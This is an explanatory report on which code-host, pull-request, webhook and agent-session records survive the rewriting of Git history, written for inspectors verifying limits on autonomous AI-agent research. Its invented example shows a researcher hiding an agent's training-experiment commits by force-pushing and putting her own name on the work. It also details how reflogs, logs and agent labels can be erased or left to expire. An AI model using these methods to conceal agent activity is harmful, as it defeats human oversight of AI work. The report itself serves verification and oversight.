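# Server-side and third-party records that survive the rewriting of a code repository's history

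## What rewriting a repository's history removes and what it leaves

A code repository holds a software project's files and their earlier versions. Programmers use it to share work, find out when a fault was introduced and return to older versions. Git is the most widely used program for managing repositories. Each developer normally has a complete copy (a clone), and the team exchanges changes through a shared copy on a server. The software or service that stores the shared copy is the code host. GitHub and GitLab are well-known hosts, and some companies run their own.

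Git records a project's past as a chain of commits, each containing a state of the files, a message, an author's name, dates and a link to the commit before it. Git also lets a developer rewrite this history by replacing or removing commits, so that the repository shows a different past. Rewriting changes only the repository, and other records exist outside it. The host logs who sent what and when, test servers record which commit they tested, and colleagues and archives have copies.

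An inspector would need those other records if a law or treaty limited the AI research that a lab may leave to AI agents (language-model programs that write code and run experiments with little supervision). The inspector would naturally look for such work in the repository, but the lab controls it and can remove an agent's commits or put a person's name on them with a few commands. Running these commands is not by itself a sign of bad faith, since developers use them every day to tidy their work.

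### How Git stores commits

Git stores its data as objects. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree lists the names in a directory, each with the identifier of the matching blob or subdirectory. According to Git's manual, every commit contains the identifier of the top-level tree, the identifiers of any parent commits, an author and a committer with a time for each, and a message. An ordinary commit has one parent, the first commit has none, and a merge commit has two or more. Git stores whole files instead of differences, but it reuses what has not changed. A commit that alters two files in a project of 1,000 adds two new blobs and reuses the existing ones for the other 998.

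Each object's identifier is a cryptographic hash of its type and contents: a short string that comes out completely different if a single character of the input changes. For a commit the input includes the parent's hash. In a chain of three commits, with H as the hash function, the third has the identifier

hash(3) = H(files of 3, hash(2), author, committer, dates, message)

and hash(2) depends in the same way on hash(1). One commit hash therefore fixes the whole past behind it. Suppose a developer corrects one word in the message of commit 2. The corrected commit has a new hash. Commit 3 contained the old hash, so Git has to build a replacement for commit 3 as well, and for everything after it. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, call this a "snowball effect": if a million commits follow the altered one, all million get new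 identifiers. Commit 1 keeps its hash. Somebody who holds an old copy can thus compare it with the new one and find the oldest commit that differs, which is where the editing began.

A branch is a name that points to one commit. When a developer adds a commit, Git moves the name forward to it. The branch's history consists of the commits Git finds by following parent links back from there. A commit contains its parent's hash but no information about its children, so if someone moves the branch name back two commits, the two newest commits become unreachable, meaning no branch or tag (a name that normally stays on one commit) leads to them. Git may still have them in storage.

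### Amending, rebasing, squashing and force pushing

Objects never change after Git creates them, so no Git command edits an existing commit. Every form of rewriting creates new commits and moves a branch name to the latest one.

When a developer amends the latest commit to fix a mistake, Git creates a second commit with the same parent and moves the branch to it. Rebasing copies a series of commits onto a different parent, and the developer can reorder, split, edit or drop commits along the way. Even a copy that makes exactly the same change gets a new hash, because its parent is different. Squashing combines several commits into one. The final files can be identical, but the branch loses the intermediate states and the separate author fields. Special tools such as git-filter-repo can remove a file from the entire history, and GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends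 git-filter-repo for passwords committed by mistake.

All of this happens on the developer's own machine. The shared copy changes only when the developer pushes (sends) the commits to the server. To prevent commits from being lost, the server accepts a normal push only if the commit at the tip of its branch is an ancestor of the new one. A rewritten history fails this test, but a force push skips it. Leon writes in *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets* that the command tells the server to move the branch pointer to exactly the developer's commit, even if that discards history. A host can forbid force pushes on chosen branches, but anyone with the right to change that setting can lift the ban for as long as the rewrite takes.

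Leon lists ordinary reasons for a force push: removing a password, undoing a bad merge, or tidying a personal branch before showing it to colleagues. In public code, Rapaport and colleagues found that 38% of alterations were on the branches of pull requests (proposals to merge a set of commits), where contributors commonly clean up before merging. Another 10% were on branches belonging to Renovate, a bot that rewrites its own commits as it updates a project's dependencies. An inspector who treated every rewrite as suspect would therefore flag a large number of routine ones.

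### An invented example

A hypothetical lab is bound by an agreement that forbids AI agents from planning and running training experiments on their own. On Monday, an agent using the account agent-17 pushes three commits to the main branch. Commit A fixes a bug in the data-loading code. Commit B adds a program that starts training runs, compares their results and picks the settings for the next run without human involvement. Commit C adds a settings file with the best learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large a step the model takes at each stage of training) that the program found.

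On Friday a researcher, Maria Keller, moves her copy of main back to A. She makes a commit, D, that contains the settings file but not the program, and force-pushes it from her own account. The author field of D reads "Maria Keller".

```
Monday   A <- B <- C    main
Friday   A <- D         main
              B <- C    no branch (B still points back to A)
```

Whoever clones the repository on Saturday receives A and D, and sees that an agent fixed a bug and a researcher found a good schedule. No gap is visible, because Git identifies commits by hash instead of numbering them, and D points to A just as it would if B had never existed. A colleague who cloned on Monday still has B and C, and that clone's next exchange with the server will show that the two histories have diverged. GitHub warns people who remove passwords from a repository's history that users with an older clone can notice this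 divergence and use it to find the removed data.

### Where the dropped commits go

On Friday evening, B and C still exist on the machine where the agent worked, in the host's storage, and on Keller's machine if she had fetched them.

On a developer's machine, Git keeps a reflog, a list of every commit that a branch has pointed to, with the time of each move. Anyone at that machine can read B's hash from the reflog and restore the commit. By default, according to Git's manual for its cleanup command, reflog entries last 90 days, or 30 days for commits no longer part of the current branch. Once the entry has expired, cleanup (garbage collection) deletes an unreachable object if Git last wrote it more than two weeks earlier. Cleanup starts automatically only when around 6,700 loose objects have accumulated, so on a quiet machine B may last far longer than a month. The owner can also remove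 B within seconds by setting both periods to "now" and running the cleanup by hand.

Git also does not send reflogs to the server, so they stay on the local machine. This is a serious limit for agents that work in temporary environments, as GitHub's Copilot agent does according to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*. If a lab's agents work the same way, their reflogs are probably gone within days, without anyone having meant to delete them.

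The server is a better place to look for dropped commits. In *Scaling Git's garbage collection* (2022), GitHub engineer Taylor Blau wrote that the company normally keeps unreachable data and removes it mainly when someone needs a password or key expunged. The repository for GitHub's own main code had built up nearly 60 million objects, including years of leftovers from force pushes and test merges, and a cleanup reduced that to 11.8 million. So a host can hold many years of dropped commits and then lose most of them in one maintenance job. Other hosts clean up routinely. GitLab's *git/housekeeping* code has to expire objects over time, and it schedules occasional full repacks to remove the unreachable ones.

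Since 2022, Git has been able to store unreachable objects in a separate file, called a "cruft pack", with a second file that lists when Git last wrote each one. Somebody with access to the server's disks could use that list to work out when B was last in use. The date would only be approximate, because an object from an ordinary pack takes the date of the whole pack.

Retrieving B from the server through the normal interface requires its hash. Leon surveyed 1,500 public repositories in which a developer had moved a branch back by force push without adding anything new, and could recover an average of 3.68 dropped commits per push. The hashes came from a public log of GitHub events. Some requests failed, either because routine cleanup had removed the commit or, Leon suggests, because GitHub's support staff had deleted it on request.

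Removing B from the server takes more than a force push. Under GitHub's instructions for companies that run its software on their own machines, an administrator must find every branch, tag, pull request and fork (a linked copy under another owner) that still leads to the commit, because a single remaining reference preserves it. The administrator then deletes those pull requests, runs a cleanup with immediate pruning and clears the cached pages. Keller could not do this from her own account, but a lab that runs its own server employs someone who could.

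Even if B is gone from all these places, its hash may survive in a log or message. The hash depends on everything in the commit, so if a copy of B turns up later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the copy matches Monday's commit exactly, including the author field. Without a copy, the hash shows that a commit existed but not what it contained.

### The author name and the authenticated account

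The author field proves little about who did the work, in B or in D. Git takes the name and email address from settings on the developer's machine without requiring a password, and Git's documentation lists environment variables that override those settings for a single command. The host checks identity when somebody pushes. Atlassian's *Git commits from unknown users in Bitbucket Cloud*, a page about the company's code host, explains that the server authenticates a push by key or token and that the commit author "has nothing to do with authentication". The web page for a commit can hide this distinction. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, the site links a commit to a user by matching the email address in the commit to an account, so typing somebody's address is enough to put their profile next to work they never saw.

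The actor is the account that the server authenticated for an action. In the example, the actor was agent-17 on Monday and Keller's account on Friday. If Keller had kept B and changed only its author field to her own name, any surviving host log of Monday's push would still list agent-17 as the actor. A cryptographic signature can tie a commit more firmly to a key, but it covers only that exact commit, so rewriting the commit invalidates the signature.

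Makers of coding agents have added their own labels to commits. GitHub's cloud agent signs its commits, appears as their author and lists the person who gave the task as co-author. Since March 2026, the commit message has also included a link to the agent's session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). More often, the person is the author and the agent is at most a co-author, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). These labels are part of the commit, so removing the commit from a branch removes them too. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that a contributor can write any co-author line, and that a name that looks like a tool's can belong to a human.

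Missing labels are the bigger problem for an inspector. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that whether a label appears depends on the tool's settings. The coding agent Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor, another agent, lets users and administrators turn its label off. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. A commit can therefore lack a label even if nobody meant to hide the agent.

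An inspector also can't reliably tell from the code whether an agent wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues took 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, masked the agents' signatures and tested whether software could still identify the agents' work. When agent commits made up about 6% of the total, as they actually did, the best detector had a precision of 0.332, so roughly two of every three commits it flagged came from the human group. Most of the signal came from long commit messages and large changes, and anyone who rewrites a commit can shorten its message.

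The actor is better evidence than any of this, but many agents run commands on a developer's machine, and if they push with the developer's key, the server authenticates the developer. The actor therefore separates agents from people only where the lab gives its agents their own accounts.

### Four questions for each record

An inspector looking for B can put the same questions to every record that might still have a trace of it.

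1. What does it capture? One record may hold the full text of B, another only its hash, and a third only the fact that main moved on Friday.
2. How long does it last? The retention period, after which the holder deletes the record, may be a few weeks or may have no end. An inspector who arrives a year later finds only the long-lived ones.
3. Who can erase it? Keller can clear the reflog on her own machine in a minute. The host's storage needs an administrator, and the custodian (the organisation that holds a record) may be a company outside the lab's control.
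4. Does it separate agent from human? Some records store the account that acted. Others copy the author field, which for D reads Maria Keller.

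## Logs kept by the code host

Keller's force push on Friday removes commits B and C from the main branch and also adds entries to the code host's logs. Hosts keep several logs for different purposes. A security team tracing a stolen password wants to know which login the intruder used, and a developer whose work is missing wants to know who moved the branch. An inspector would want both kinds of information and may have only a few days to get them.

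### What the host records about a push

GitHub's most useful log entry is in the push log of Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. GitHub's *Viewing push logs* lists the entry's fields, including the account, the branch, the commit hashes before and after the push, and whether the push was forced. Only site administrators can open the log.

The activity view is a web page with less detail, but anyone who can read the repository can use it. According to GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*, it covers pushes, merges, force pushes and branch changes. Users can filter it to show only force pushes and compare the files before and after each one. According to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023), customers who wanted to see pushes had to contact GitHub support until the page was introduced in 2023.

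The audit log is a security record for a whole company, covering events such as new members and changed permissions. It can also include an entry for each Git push, clone and fetch (a download of new commits). These entries give details of the login, including a hash of the access token (a long password that programs use in place of a person's login). But GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists no branch, commit hash or force-push marker for them.

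The table shows what each log would record about Friday's push. A dash means the published field list omits the item. The fields for the activity view come partly from Docs.rs' *openapi-github 0.1.0*, a reference generated from GitHub's description of its programming interface (API).

| Field | Friday's push | Push log | Activity view | Git event in audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account (actor) | Keller | yes | yes | yes |
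| Token and its permissions | Keller's token | – | – | yes |
| Protocol | HTTPS | yes | – | yes |
| Network address | Keller's laptop | yes | – | optional |
| Program used | Git on the laptop | yes | – | yes |
| Time | Friday, 18:00 | – | yes | yes |
| Branch | main | yes | yes | – |
| Hash before | C | yes | yes | – |
| Hash after | D | yes | yes | – |
| Forced | yes | yes | yes | – |

GitHub's cloud service hides the network address in the audit log until the customer turns on its display, according to *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*, a guide by Moths, a GitHub director.

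Either the push log or the activity view would show the inspector that Keller's account moved main from C to D with a force push. The inspector can use C's hash to request that commit from the server, then follow its parent link to B. Monday's entry shows that agent-17 moved main to C. That entry doesn't include B, because the host records only the branch's hash before and after each push, however many commits lie between them.

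The Git event shows which token Keller's account used, but does not indicate that the push overwrote anything. The inspector has to match the account, repository and time to connect the event with the entry in the activity view.

Git can keep a reflog on a server, as it does on a developer's machine, but by default it does not in bare repositories, the kind without working files that servers normally use. Trigger.dev's *Shai-Hulud postmortem*, published after the software company had to restore many branches following an attack, states that GitHub has no server-side reflog. On GitHub Enterprise Server, the push log does much the same job because it records the old and new hash of each push. An administrator can also read it from the command line, as a file called `audit_log` in the repository.

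### How long the entries last

GitHub's cloud service keeps Git events in its audit log for seven days and other events for 180. The event for agent-17's push on Monday expires the following Monday, three days after Keller's rewrite. A month later, an inspector can still find out who joined the company or changed its settings, but not which token pushed B.

The record has gaps even within the seven days. The audit log's web page leaves out Git events, so an administrator has to export them or request them through the API. Moths adds that the exports omit pushes made through the browser or the API. For example, if a developer merges a pull request in the browser, the main branch changes but the export has no Git event for the merge. Commits that an agent creates through the API could be missing from the export too.

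GitHub logs the export itself, including the start and end of the period exported. It keeps that entry for 180 days, like the rest of the audit log. An inspector who arrives after the Git events have expired can still learn that someone at the lab exported them, and ask for the copy.

On Enterprise Server, the enterprise owner chooses how long to keep audit log data, and the server permanently deletes older data from its disk, according to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*. The owner must also turn on Git events, which is possible only if the retention period isn't set to "infinite", so a lab that keeps its audit log forever can't have Git events in it. A lab could also have an ordinary reason to leave them off, since GitHub warns that they take up a lot of storage. Without Git events, the inspector would depend on the push log and the activity view.

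GitLab keeps its records longer than GitHub does. Its audit events have no expiry date, according to GitLab's *Audit events*, although *Audit Event data retention settings*, a proposal on the company's issue tracker, would let customers set one. GitLab records ordinary pushes in a separate table of user activity and removes entries after three years, according to GitLab's *Contributions calendar*. That is about 150 times as long as GitHub's cloud service keeps a Git event.

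According to GitLab's *Events API*, each push entry includes the account, the branch, the old and new hashes, the number of commits and the title of one commit. If the commit itself is gone, the title may still describe the work. However, when one push changes more branches than a set limit, GitLab records only how many it changed and leaves the hashes and titles blank. Removing a file from a project's entire history usually requires pushing every branch again, so a rewrite this thorough may exceed the limit and leave an entry without those details.

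Huawei's code host, CodeArts Repo, has an activity page that shows all pushes "up to the present", including the creation and deletion of branches, according to Huawei Cloud's *Viewing Activities*. The large difference between hosts suggests that GitHub chose its one-week limit based on storage and cost, and that an agreement could reasonably require a longer one.

### Streams and webhooks

Customers who want to keep Git events for longer can have GitHub stream them to storage they control, such as an Amazon S3 bucket or the log-analysis program Splunk. GitHub introduced this in 2021. In *Audit log streaming is now in public beta*, GitHub expected Git events to make up most of the events any large customer generates, which helps explain why it deletes its own copy so soon. GitLab can also send an event whenever an authenticated user pushes, pulls or clones, according to its *Audit event schema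 and examples*.

An audit log stream only covers activity after the customer enables it, so an inspector can't set one up later to recover earlier pushes. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* also warns that events may be lost from a misconfigured stream unless the customer fixes it within six days. An owner can delete the stream at any time. Some events arrive twice, so two identical entries don't prove that two pushes occurred.

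Streaming makes it practical to watch for unusual pushes as they happen. In Moths's guide, an engineering manager at the design company Figma describes feeding the audit logs into a system that raises alerts. Figma lets staff override its branch protections in emergencies, and the alerts show the company when they do. At the hypothetical lab, a similar alert might have gone off on Friday if Keller had needed to lift a ban on force pushes.

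Webhooks create further copies, usually without anyone intending to preserve evidence. A webhook is a message that the host sends to another server when something happens, often to tell a test server that there is new code to test. RWX's *GitHub Push Trigger*, the documentation of a testing service, lists the branch, the new hash, the latest commit's message and the sender's username among the fields that arrive with each push. Such a message on Monday would have included C's hash, and the test server could have kept it long after the force push.

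GitHub keeps its own copies of these webhook messages for only a few days. On the cloud service, administrators can view the full messages for three days, according to GitHub's *Viewing webhook deliveries*. On Enterprise Server, they have seven days. GitHub's *Webhook Deliveries API* (2021) gave the cloud period as 30 days, so an agreement that relied on GitHub's retention period then would now have a 27-day gap. If an administrator deletes a webhook to stop the messages, the audit log records the deletion.

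### Bot accounts, tokens and agent sessions

The account name is the simplest sign of automated work, and each log would list agent-17 for Monday's push. GitHub's newer field lists have separate markers for bots and AI agents. The distinction matters to an inspector because a program like Renovate, which follows fixed rules, would hardly count as automated research.

For agents that run on GitHub's own platform, a log entry includes the agent marker, an identifier for the agent's session and the name of the person who started it, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. Administrators can filter the last 180 days of the log for these entries. A filtered page that also includes agents from other companies became generally available in February 2026, as announced in GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026).

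These entries record what an agent did on the host but not what someone asked it to do. The security firm Cantina points out in *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* that GitHub's audit log excludes the prompts a user sends to Copilot locally. Since July 2026, some customers have been able to get those prompts through a separate stream, described in GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). The stream includes prompts, responses and tool calls (actions a model asks its software to carry out, such as running a command) from Copilot in the cloud, on the command line and in several code editors.

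GitHub's documentation still labels the feature a public preview. It is open to companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally, and an owner has to switch it on. Without a stream, the owner can request only the last 48 hours of records. Each record has the user's ID, the time and the text of a request or response. GitHub shortens the text if the record would exceed one megabyte.

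GitLab keeps a similar record of each session with its own agent, Duo, containing the inputs, the context given to the model, a timeline and the outputs.

Unlike push logs, session records could show how much of the research an agent did by itself. If agent-17 had been a Copilot agent and the lab had streamed its sessions, the stream would probably contain the code of B, since an agent writes files through tool calls. It would also contain Keller's instructions. From these, an inspector could tell whether Keller had planned the experiments and asked the agent to type them up, or had told it to find a better learning-rate schedule by itself. Under a limit on research by AI agents, that difference could determine whether the work was allowed.

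Frontier labs make their own coding agents, which do not appear in Copilot's session stream. If such an agent pushes from the lab's machines, GitHub's logs show an account, a token and the name of a program, but not the session. The lab's own systems may have a record of the session.

### An agent with a person's credentials

If an agent pushes with Keller's key, every log records the push as Keller's, leaving only the token, network address, program used and timing as indirect signs of the agent.

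In November 2025, malicious software stole the credentials of an engineer at Trigger.dev, and an intruder used the engineer's GitHub account unnoticed for 17 hours. The audit logs recorded 669 cloning actions under that account, 527 from machines in the United States and 142 from India, while the engineer was in Germany. On the second day, the logs recorded the engineer's normal work from Germany alongside downloads from the United States.

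The intruder then force-pushed 199 branches in 16 repositories within ten minutes. The new commits listed Linus Torvalds, who created Git, as their author. Neither the author field nor the authenticated account correctly identified the intruder, and only the location distinguished the intruder from the engineer. The company restored all the branches within seven hours, partly by looking up the old hashes in GitHub's record of push events.

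An access token can link accounts as well as tell users apart. *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot* (Robert) reports that after an attack on the security scanner Trivy, its maintainers concluded that two accounts belonged to the same actor. One of the accounts was an AI bot called hackerbot-claw. The maintainers based their conclusion on the country, the program name and the hash of the access token.

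Neither method would help much if the agent runs on Keller's own laptop, because it would have the same address as Keller and could use the same key and copy of Git. Speed might show that the activity was automated, but not whether an agent or a simple script was responsible. Trigger.dev took it as a clear sign of automation when its intruder closed a dozen pull requests in three seconds. But an agent that works for six hours and pushes once would look like a person in the logs.

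A lab could avoid most of this problem by giving each agent its own token, even where the agent works under a person's account. Git events for the agent's pushes would then have a different token hash. The lab would also need to record which token belonged to which agent and to issue the tokens before the work began, since nobody can add the distinction to old entries.

### Server logs in Waymo v. Uber

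Repository logs were central evidence in a trade secrets lawsuit that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, filed against Uber in February 2017. The suit concerned files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before leaving to found a company that Uber then bought. The files were on a server running Subversion (SVN), a version control system older than Git.

Waymo supported its claim with sworn testimony from Gary Brown, a Google forensic engineer. Brown cited Google's network logs to show that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 files to a company laptop, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech*. The criminal charges that followed, in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2019), dated the download to 11 December 2015, nearly seven weeks before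 Levandowski resigned. Twenty-six of the 33 counts concerned files from the SVN server.

Uber did not dispute that the download had happened. Its lawyers argued that the server sent the files automatically when Levandowski logged on, and *Smoking Gun Or Red Herring* (Bayles, 2018) describes a day of the trial on which a series of computer experts testified about this. Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who designed the server, gave Uber some support. Courthouse News reported that Zbrozek had told Waymo's lawyers in 2016 that "we all do full checkouts", meaning complete downloads. Zbrozek also did not know of anyone who monitored them.

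Evidence from other machines made the innocent explanation harder to believe. Waymo's lawyer told the court that Levandowski had connected a card reader to the company laptop for eight hours after the download. The lawyer also said 24,000 files had been deleted from Levandowski's personal laptop. According to Courthouse News, these included all but seven of the original 14,000. The companies settled during the trial, so the jury never decided between the two accounts.

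The server log established who downloaded what and when, but not why. Similarly, an inspector could use the log to prove that Keller's account replaced C with D in the force push, but not why. Keller could answer that developers tidy their branches every day.

The case also depended on log retention, since Google could still consult its logs in 2016 and 2017, long after the download. On GitHub's cloud service today, the equivalent event would be a clone, which the activity view doesn't list. The Git event would expire after a week unless the customer had streamed it elsewhere.

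Google, moreover, wanted its logs to survive, because they supported Waymo's case. A lab hiding restricted research would want the opposite.

### Whether the lab can change the logs

A lab that runs its own server can interfere with the logs on it. On Enterprise Server, an administrator with command-line access can reach the push log as a file. The owner can also shorten the retention period, which makes the server delete older audit entries. GitHub runs the machines for its cloud service, so the lab's staff can't reach the log files there, but they can wait a week for the Git events to disappear.

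One push leaves traces in many places, and changing all of them consistently is hard. To hide a force push, somebody would have to edit the push log and the activity view, remove the Git event, find its streamed copy, and alter or delete the records on every test server and chat channel that received a webhook. Trigger.dev's staff noticed an attack on the company because a chat channel filled up with notices of force pushes. Few people would think of every copy, and an inspector can detect the change from a single copy that disagrees with the rest.

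A cloud vendor may also keep records that it doesn't show its customers. GitHub's support staff could look up pushes before customers had a page for doing so, and Trigger.dev asked them for additional access logs after the attack. The lab can't edit these records, but the vendor may delete them on its own schedule.

The strength of this reply depends on who controls the copies. If one lab owns the server, the storage for the stream and the chat archive, a small group of administrators could change them all. Streaming then protects well against Keller acting alone, but adds little protection against a decision by the lab's management. The protection is much stronger if the stream goes to storage that another organisation owns. The lab could still cut off the stream, but it couldn't remove entries that had already arrived. The interruption would be visible, because GitHub puts the time in the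 name of each file it delivers and a busy lab produces Git events around the clock. A tamper-evident log would make even the storage owner's edits detectable.

Expiry is a more likely cause of missing entries than forgery, and it is harder to object to. A lab with no Git events from last month may just have kept GitHub's default retention period. The inspector could not treat the missing events as evidence of anything unless an agreement had required the lab to keep them. The agreement would therefore have to settle how long logs are kept, where they are streamed and the use of separate agent accounts before the research it limits begins.

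## Pull requests and code review records

GitHub's cloud service deletes Git events after a week, but a pull request normally stays for as long as the repository exists. It also contains much more than a log entry does: the proposed code, the discussion, the reviewers' approvals, the test results and a timeline of changes to the branch.

In the example, agent-17 pushed straight to main. Suppose instead that the lab requires review, and that on Monday the agent opened pull request 212 to merge B and C from a separate branch. A colleague then commented on the line in B that picks the settings for the next training run. On Friday, Keller force-pushes the agent's branch so that it contains only D, and merges it. The pull request still shows signs of B, although the main branch again does not.

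### Comments and notices that refer to old commits

Hosts such as GitHub store reviews in a database separate from the Git repository, so rewriting a branch doesn't delete them. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request review comments*, a comment on a line of code includes the hash of the commit the reviewer originally commented on, the file's name, the reviewer's account and a fragment of the surrounding code. Reviewers normally comment on the latest commit, so the colleague's comment would have C's hash. The fragment would preserve a few lines of B's program even if no copy of B survived.

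A code review comment can keep the hash of a commit that the repository no longer has. In a bug report on GitHub's forum, *GraphQL API originalCommit is null*, a user found that the GraphQL API returned nothing for a comment's original commit, while another GitHub interface still returned the hash. The user's explanation was that Git no longer had the commit and only the GraphQL API checked for it. Coelho, Tsantalis and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case in *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests*, in which reviewers had commented on two commits that were no longer accessible through the pull request.

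Approvals and test results also apply to a particular version. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) notes that the review systems Gerrit and Phabricator expose the time of each approval. If the colleague approved pull request 212 on Wednesday, the approval was for C, and D reached main without anyone reviewing it.

When someone force-pushes a pull request's branch, GitHub adds a notice to the timeline. GitHub's *Issue event types* lists the account and the time among the event's fields, and on the web page the notice links to the latest commits before and after the push. For pull request 212, the notice would show that Keller replaced C with D but, like the push log, wouldn't include B.

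An older API reference from GitHub also describes an event for force pushes to a pull request's base branch, the branch it would merge into. The event includes the account and both hashes. So even if agent-17 had pushed B straight to main, any other pull request into main that was open on Friday might have recorded Keller's force push.

### References that keep old commits reachable

GitHub gives each pull request its own reference, a name that points to its latest commit, as a branch name does. According to GitHub's *Checking out pull requests locally*, users can fetch this reference but can't push to it, and the changes remain available even if the author deletes the fork they came from. Truffle Security's *Securely open sourcing on GitHub* explains that they also survive the deletion of the branch. If Keller had merged B and C unchanged and rewritten main a month later, the inspector could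 still find them through the reference for pull request 212, without knowing a hash.

The reference gives less protection when somebody rewrites the pull request's own branch, because the reference moves to the new commit. After Friday's force push, it points to D, and C becomes unreachable unless something else still points to C. In *See old versions of a GitHub pull request as remote branches*, a reviewer who had run into this problem asked for a numbered reference to the version before each force push.

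GitHub may still have C in storage. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked passwords, says that a pull request still mentions dropped commits after a force push and that anyone with a commit's hash can open it. It also reported that the first four characters of the hash were enough to open a commit, so an attacker could try all 65,536 combinations in about half a day per repository. An inspector could use the same method to look for dropped commits without a log, though it would work less well in a large repository, where many hashes share their first four characters.

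Gerrit, which Google developed for Android, keeps the numbered versions that the reviewer wanted. Each upload of a change is a patch set with its own reference, so a developer who amends a commit and uploads it again creates patch set 2, and patch set 1 stays available. Gerrit matches the new upload to the existing change by an identifier in the commit message. If Keller gave D the same identifier as C, Gerrit would list both as versions of one change. If she used a new identifier, D would appear as an unrelated change, but the agent's uploads would remain under their own numbers. A lab that builds its own review system can decide whether to keep every version.

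### Copies in mailboxes

Review activity also produces notifications, which many developers receive by email. For example, a push to an open pull request on the code host Forgejo adds a timeline comment and sends an email, according to Forgejo's *Refresh the reference of the closed PR when reopening*. Emails about comments usually quote the text, so if the colleague later edits or deletes the comment about B, the earlier wording stays in recipients' mailboxes.

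How long the emails last depends on the lab's mail system and its retention period, which may be unrelated to the code host's. The lab is usually the custodian, so emails protect better against Keller than against the lab's management. Developers can turn notifications off, and an agent that reviews code may not have a mailbox, so an inspector would find the fewest emails where agents review each other's work.

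### How often the old version survives

In *Recovering Revisions of Pull Requests with Altered History*, Sun, Randrianaina and colleagues (2026) measured how common these force pushes are and how many of the old versions researchers can still compare. They chose 1,445 active GitHub software projects with at least 1,000 forks each and downloaded the web pages of 935,011 pull requests from February to July 2025. A program searched each page for "force-pushed" and took the old and new hashes from the links in the notice.

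The program found 568,218 force pushes in 242,624 pull requests, 26% of the total. All but 79 of the projects had at least one force push. Pull requests account for only part of the rewriting on GitHub. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) counted 166.7 million force pushes of all kinds there.

The researchers then looked up both commits of each pair and traced where the pull request's commits branched off from the base branch.

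| Old and new version | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Branch off at the same commit | 235,296 | 41.4% |
| Branch off at different commits | 210,837 | 37.1% |
| Unresolved | 122,085 | 21.5% |

Of the unresolved pairs, 70 had no common ancestor. Sun and colleagues attribute the other 122,015 to "deleted commits or branches", but don't give separate numbers. The difference matters because people often delete branches. According to GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*, anyone with write access can delete the branch once the pull request is closed, and the commits may still be in storage. Another 448 pairs failed at a later step because commits had disappeared.

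Both versions were still available in about 78% of cases. In the other 22%, the notice survived but at least one version may have been gone. The study can't show how often the notice itself disappears, because the researchers found the force pushes by looking for notices. These were also public projects that, unlike a lab hiding restricted research, mostly had no reason to destroy old versions.

Sun and colleagues point out that the missing commits and branches would still have been available if they had analysed each force push when it happened. They provide a program that posts a link to a comparison of the old and new versions whenever a pull request receives new commits. An agreement could require a similar program that also copies the old version to storage outside the lab's control.

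### Separating a pull request's changes from updates to main

Directly comparing the two versions doesn't always show an inspector what Keller removed. Developers often rebase a pull request to bring it up to date with main. The new version then contains everything colleagues have merged in the meantime, so a direct comparison mixes their changes with the author's.

Suppose colleagues changed 40 other files on main during the week. On Friday, Keller rebases the pull request onto the latest main and removes the agent's program in the same step. A direct comparison of C with D lists 41 changed files, and the inspector has to notice that one of them is the missing program.

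AntiDiffamine, a method by Sun et al., finds the commits on the base branch where the old and new versions branch off. If they are the same, a direct comparison works. Otherwise, AntiDiffamine copies the old version's commits onto the new version's starting point and compares the result with the new version. In the example, it would copy B and C onto the latest main. The colleagues' 40 files would then be identical on both sides, so the comparison would show only the removed program.

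The copying worked without conflicts for 76.2% of the pairs with different starting points. In this group, the median direct comparison covered 31 files and 575 added lines, and the median fell to zero after the copying. Of all pairs with different starting points, 45.9% had no remaining difference, which means the developer had only brought the branch up to date. An inspector could set these pairs aside.

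Another 21.9% had conflicts, where the old version and the updates to main changed the same lines. The method resolved these automatically by giving priority to the new version. An inspector should check these by hand, because the automatic choice could hide the change that matters. The remaining 1.9% needed a person to resolve the conflicts.

The researchers also tested the method on Kubernetes, a large project for running software across many machines. They took 124 cases in which a force push had turned a failing test run into a passing one, and two people marked the files whose changes had fixed the problem. The average precision (the share of listed files that the two people had marked) was 0.02 for direct comparisons and 0.54 with the method. The method still lists many irrelevant files, but it leaves far fewer for a person to read.

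Git's range-diff command tries to match each old commit with a new one. It could help an inspector see that B has no counterpart in the new version, whereas AntiDiffamine shows the overall change to the files. Range-diff matches commits by similarity, so it can pair them wrongly. Inspectors still need this step with Gerrit's patch sets, because earlier research cited by Sun and colleagues found the same mixing of changes there.

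### Hiding or deleting a pull request

Hosts differ in who can delete a pull request. In *Delete an unmerged pull request*, kazitek asked GitHub's forum how to remove one opened by mistake. The reply was that users couldn't, and that support staff deleted pull requests only if they contained sensitive information such as passwords. GitHub adds, in the cloud version of its guide to removing sensitive data, that its staff will help only if replacing the affected passwords or keys isn't enough. Keller could not have the pull request deleted or B purged just because they were embarrassing.

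If a lab runs GitHub on its own machines, its administrator can do both without having to ask. Users of Oracle's code host can permanently delete a pull request along with its comments and attachments, according to Oracle's *Deleting a Pull Request*.

Since July 2026, GitHub repository administrators have also been able to archive pull requests, individually or in bulk (*Repository admins can archive pull requests*, GitHub, 2026). Archiving keeps the history but hides it from everyone except administrators, and other visitors get a "not found" error. An inspector with an ordinary account could therefore mistake an archived pull request for one that never existed. Administrators can list all archived pull requests using a search filter.

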